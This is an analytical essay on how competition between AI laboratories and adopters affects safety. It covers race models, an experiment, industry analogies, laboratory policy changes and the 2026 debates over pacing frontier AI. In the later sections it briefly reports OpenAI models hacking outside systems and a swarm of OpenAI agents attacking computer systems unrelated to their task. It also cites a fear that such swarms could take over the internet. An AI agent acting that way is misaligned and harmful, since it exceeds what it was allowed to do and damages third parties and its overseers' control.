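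One of their examples shows how far competition can move that point. If the unit of time is a year, progress makes each firm's market about 30% more valuable a year, and competition for market share adds 50 percentage points to the reward for continuing when the firms are level. That competition may keep them going until the hazard reaches 0.8 a year, when they would otherwise have stopped at 0.3.

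If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection prevents this but gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. If a firm strongly suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops, it never stops either. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

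In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September, firms can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β (beta). What happens depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds:

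- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because both would earn more by racing together.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.
- Between the two, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both possible outcomes, as in an assurance game.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. So greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, if the firms recognise the danger. Both firms in the model know the hazard exactly. If one believed the hazard was 0.4 when it was really 0.9, that firm would see no reason to slow down.

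Secrecy weakens restraint too, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose the hazard is 0.7 a year once capability is ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits heavily, at a rate of 3 a year. By the model's formula, firms then keep to a safe pace only if they learn of each other's progress within about ten weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases risk, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind skimps on safety. Information can also encourage restraint, because a firm that can see its rival has slowed down can do the same with less risk of falling behind.

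At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a slowdown if all their competitors joined it. If they meant it, their companies are closer to the middle range than to the lowest, and their difficulty is trusting each other to slow down.

### When competition makes AI safer

Competition has the opposite effect when customers punish unsafe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that buy access to a language model from one provider. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lose the agency money and damage its reputation, so preventing them lowers its costs, as a more efficient machine would.

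The earlier example of two firms selling identical goods shows the result. Suppose each firm's unit cost is $30, of which $2 comes from AI accidents that safety training would eliminate. If neither firm buys the training, each earns $544 a year. Before subtracting the cost of training, a firm that buys it earns $64 more if its rival hasn't bought it and $62 more if its rival has. If both buy it, each earns only $32 more than if neither did, because lower costs lead to lower prices. At any cost between $32 and $62 a year, both firms buy the training, even though both would earn more if neither did. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the adoption example, but here it increases safety.

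Tsoy finds that firms in this position generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every customer but it can't charge them for the full benefit. More competitors can also reduce each firm's spending, since a firm that sells less has fewer accidents to prevent. Fines for accidents raise spending, but strict requirements can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

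The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its result depends on the cost of an accident falling on the firm that could have prevented it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that firms have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that reckless releases could damage a developer's reputation, which may give it more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. But it also warned that firms in highly competitive markets tend to invest too little in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little and network effects are strong. Frontier AI has high fixed costs, at least. The 2025 report drew on theory and studies of other industries because direct studies of AI were lacking.

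Liability can make a firm take into account the harm it does to others. If the laboratory in the opening example had to compensate its two rivals, skipping the test would cost it $2.7 billion on average, so it would run the test. However, a company worth $90 billion can pay for at most a tenth of $900 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it account for the rest. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could tell which laboratories were careless and charged them more before anything went wrong. Insurers would have to do this while, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), competition is driving a race to the bottom.

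In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader chooses more safety when its lead is larger, which supports Anthropic's argument that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety. But teams in the model get their leads by chance, whereas real laboratories have to race for them and may neglect safety in the process. A leader also doesn't always use its lead for safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader may pause if safety research is close behind, but it keeps racing if safety research is far behind because waiting isn't worthwhile.

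### Which assumptions matter, and what they mean for adopters

Whether competition raises or lowers safety depends mainly on who bears the harm and on whether precautions help a firm sell its products or delay their release. A laboratory can face pressure in both directions at once. Law firms will switch suppliers within weeks if its model invents legal cases, but no customer will notice if the model slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. Competition could therefore lead the laboratory to spend more on reliability and less on preventing disasters, and this shift would not be visible in its total safety budget.

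An ordinary adopter is usually in the position of Tsoy's travel agency. An insurer that buys a chatbot a month before its rivals doesn't win the whole market, and it pays for the mistakes if the chatbot misquotes prices. Models of racing laboratories therefore give little reason to expect competition to make such firms careless. There is more reason to worry when the people harmed can't tell they've been harmed or can't leave, as when a bank's system wrongly rejects loan applicants who never learn why. Armies have no customers to lose, so this kind of market pressure doesn't restrain them.

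Adopters also affect the race between laboratories by how they buy. The first laboratory to arrive might not win Gan's prize, partly because customers can switch to a later model. If easy switching halved the strength of the contest, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 49%, a larger drop than one laboratory achieves by stopping almost all its capability research. A single company's contract would make no visible difference, but a government that required its suppliers to make switching easy would reduce the reward for being first without slowing its own adoption.

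## What competition has done to safety in practice

Models of races between laboratories predict that people take more risks when a rival is close and speed decides who wins. This is difficult to test on real laboratories because nobody can observe the same company with and without competitors, so two researchers put volunteers in a simplified race instead.

### An experiment with paired players

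In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played an AI race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, which could affect only players who won or tied. The risk was proportional to the player's share of Unsafe choices, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

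Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that a separate measure of each player's attitude to risk would predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk made no significant difference.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 1.8 times as high (p = 0.002).

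The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Researchers who search for patterns after their predictions fail will find some by chance, so the result about opponents is worth testing again, and the one about falling behind may not replicate.

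Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, if players do copy each other, restraint could spread the same way recklessness does.

### Scientists, aircraft makers and garages

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found stronger evidence in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and get most of the credit if they publish first. Their paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of each structure's quality. The proteins that looked most important beforehand attracted the most competitors, and teams finished those structures faster but at lower quality.

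To check whether important proteins are just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists in large publicly funded projects, who had less to gain from publishing first. The link between a protein's importance and poor-quality work was much weaker among them, which suggests that rushing explains a good part of it. In a related study, they found that teams who lost a race still received about 45% of the two competing papers' combined citations. Structural biologists they surveyed had expected a larger penalty for losing, so some of the rush came from an exaggerated fear.

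Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a hurried response to a rival can compromise safety. In 2011 American Airlines was about to place a large order for Airbus's new, more efficient A320neo. Boeing set aside the idea of a new aircraft and instead fitted bigger engines to the 737. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

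Investigators for the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule on the 737 MAX. Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable disaster, so competition alone can't explain the crashes. Boeing lost more than $20 billion, so knowing it would bear the cost of an accident had not made it careful enough. In Tsoy's model, firms invest in safety to avoid such losses, but a firm that underestimates a danger has little reason to pay to remove it.

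Competition can harm safety when customers want lower standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), a study by Bennett, Pierce and colleagues of vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, found that garages with more local competitors were more likely to pass a car. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the pollution affected other people. By contrast, fatal accident rates on American airlines kept falling after the government opened the industry to more competition in 1978. Passengers care about crashes, and the government kept its safety rules when it stopped controlling fares and routes.

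### How two laboratories made room for their rivals' behaviour

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Anthropic already had a similar exception in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious risk, its own contribution would be small.

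Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its 2023 safety policy. It had originally promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of proving whether a model is dangerous. It argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

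| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What permits weaker safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | No trigger: the strictest measures are now recommendations for the industry |
| What the company must do | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and check that it adds little risk of severe harm | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Publish regular risk reports and a plan for safety work |
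| What remains | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | No stated minimum | A possible delay if Anthropic is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant |

OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic's new policy is based on the assumption that rivals won't hold back. Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its competitors would continue at the same speed whatever Anthropic did. But its promise to pause might have influenced them, and withdrawing it gave them one less reason to consider pausing themselves.

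OpenAI's test of whether loosening its safeguards adds much risk also has a weakness. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one unprotected model, a second adds little danger and a third adds even less, so each company can justify loosening its safeguards. If the first developer then fixes its model, the criminals can still use the other two.

### How much goes to safety

AI laboratories rarely publish what share of their computing power or staff they devote to safety. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always spent "a substantial fraction" of its efforts on studying, addressing and publicising AI risks, but gave no number.

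In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune magazine reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Competition may explain why the products came first, but a company with no rivals might also have preferred to use its chips for products it could sell.

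For comparison, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Even an accurate figure for safety spending would need a definition of what counts as safety. A company could count training a chatbot not to insult customers, although it would do that anyway to keep their business.

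In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newer models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, which may explain some of the reduction. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

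More recently, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's AI models began hacking outside systems. The racing models predict that companies will ignore warnings, though companies without close rivals ignore them too.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

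In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general sale and, at some cost to itself, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was less certain. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

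The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So Anthropic gave up sales temporarily but did not abandon the market, and it kept developing new models.

Anthropic probably lost less by waiting because of its lead. Customers who wanted a model that good at exploiting flaws could not easily buy one elsewhere, and rivals could not train on the answers of a model they couldn't use. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that leaders take more care when their lead is larger. It also means that the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done with a competitor one week behind.

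### From a conditional pause to a call for pacing

Two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic set out its terms for slowing AI development. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successor without people directing the work, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company argued that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to someone else.

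OpenAI gave a different reason for not acting alone, saying that decisions about the pace of innovation "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is a reasonable argument for government rules, but it applies just as much to a lab that speeds up. OpenAI did act alone in August, when it slowed work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

Then in September, Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

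He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each laboratory gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
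2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is another competitor, wrote "Dario is right". In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, and quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

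Altman's quick promise is good evidence that a rival will match a safety measure that barely slows it down. Getting rivals to slow development itself was harder. The heads of three competing companies had now said publicly that they wanted to slow down, so none could easily claim that the others refused. The main obstacle they still named was legal. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking that law.

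### Sacks's answer and the objections about China

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to slow down without an antitrust waiver. He argued that because they were the frontier, the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them, and he opposed a government approval system.

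Sacks was right that no antitrust law stops a company from slowing down by itself. A company that believes its product might cause a catastrophe also has a reason to slow down whatever its rivals do, which weakens the laboratories' position. But in Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as the same restraint by all three. A laboratory can therefore sincerely want a common limit and still see little use in stopping alone, the only option Sacks offered.

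Other officials objected that slowing down would help China. Trump, who had already said he wanted to keep the American lead, wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026) reported Johnson's and Bessent's remarks, crediting Reuters, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

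Johnson was responding to a stronger proposal than Amodei's. Amodei wanted training to continue more slowly, and his company also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. If Kahl's estimate of a six-month lead still holds, a delay of a few weeks would use up only part of it. None of the officials said how long the country could safely delay. Without such a figure, fear of China can be used to reject a pause of any length.

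### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also mentions possible future laws.

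Six competitors publicly agreed on safety procedures within three weeks of Amodei's essay, so rivalry does not prevent every kind of joint restraint. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. But the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so a company could sign it and keep its promises without falling further behind.

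Investors also put pressure on laboratories, and an agreement among the laboratories would not remove it. On the day of the accord, journalists reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its own share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

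### Fourteen days and six weeks

At the end of November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced two delays of its own. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve its work on alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted this. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace METR measured, a rival that kept going for six weeks would increase the length of the tasks its models can do by about 30%.

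The second delay is an experiment in which Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, every laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

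A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the laboratory back by

w × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model speeds up research by 20%, work that takes the laboratory 14 days with the old model would have taken about 11.7 days, so the laboratory loses only about 2.3 days.

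| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Time lost if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the offer pitifully small even without this correction. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that AI would escape human control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity at most 84 more days, or only 14 if each new model made research 20% faster than the last.

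Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. This is one side of a debate about whether laboratories should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that they should not, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument.

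Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but would like everyone to wait 60 to 90, so as a rough measure, competition shortens its wait by at least 46 days. The six-week delay complicates this estimate, because Anthropic accepted it without a promise from anyone else. If it could accept that delay, it could probably accept a waiting period longer than 14 days, especially since the wait slows its research so little. Competition may well prevent Anthropic from stopping for a year, but it is a weak reason for choosing two weeks instead of four.

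Amodei defends staying in the race because a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can still influence others to some extent when it is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing on both AI development and safety practices is not worthwhile. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, and a company can race towards them from second place.

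Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. If they are right, the competitors that matter most for a short delay are American, and Congress could bind all of them with one law. Amodei is asking for such a law, and a company that was only using its rivals as an excuse would have little reason to do that. The test will be whether Anthropic still supports a bill that would burden it more than its rivals.

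### The response from China

Chinese officials had rejected a slowdown as soon as Amodei proposed it. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. But the government does not dismiss the risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security that weekend listed six dangers of AI, including a threat to the regime's security.

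Trump and President Xi met later that month. The White House says they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump still rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), which also reported the accord.

Senior Chinese advisers again rejected the laboratories' proposal at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without letting various concerns hold back progress. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion the next day, according to Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

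Gao's response does not prove that China would refuse to slow down, though American supporters of racing can cite it as proof. He is an adviser, and he was responding to a plan that would keep China behind. Amodei wants both coordination with China and export controls on chips, and the experts Qi quotes regard both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. A government that refuses to slow down while another keeps its lead might still accept equal limits. Neither the United States nor China has offered the other equal limits, so nobody yet knows whether China would refuse them.

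Chinese laboratories might not take more care in a slower race. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around a Chinese AI conference, found that these laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority. Their government's requirements may therefore influence them more than Anthropic's actions do.

### Safety when companies adopt in a hurry

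A business that installs software before it is ready usually endangers only itself and its customers. The trading firm Knight Capital did this in August 2012, when it updated its software to join a New York Stock Exchange programme on the programme's first day. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server began sending unintended orders. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes and soon had to sell itself to a competitor. The software was ordinary automation rather than modern AI, but Knight had a clear competitive reason to be ready on time, and no second person checked the technician's work.

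Evidence on AI itself is less dramatic. Google's DORA research group, which surveys software teams, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in the stability of software releases. The researchers suspected that AI made it easy to write large batches of code, which are riskier to release than small ones. The survey can't show that AI caused the drop, and tools have improved since, but the result suggests that teams should strengthen their testing before they let AI write much more of their code.

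Many companies have skipped simpler precautions. In its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, IBM found that 97% of organisations that had suffered a breach involving their AI systems lacked proper access controls for those systems. IBM sells security products, and the report does not show how many companies without such a breach lacked the same controls. It also does not show that competition caused the neglect, since companies overlook such precautions even when they face no competitive pressure.

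Some hospitals have adopted AI carelessly without an obvious race. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system from the records company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The system came with record-keeping software the hospitals already had, so convenience may have mattered more than fear of rivals. A hospital could have run the system for a few months without showing doctors the alerts, then compared the alerts with the doctors' diagnoses, and it would have lost few, if any, patients to rivals by waiting.
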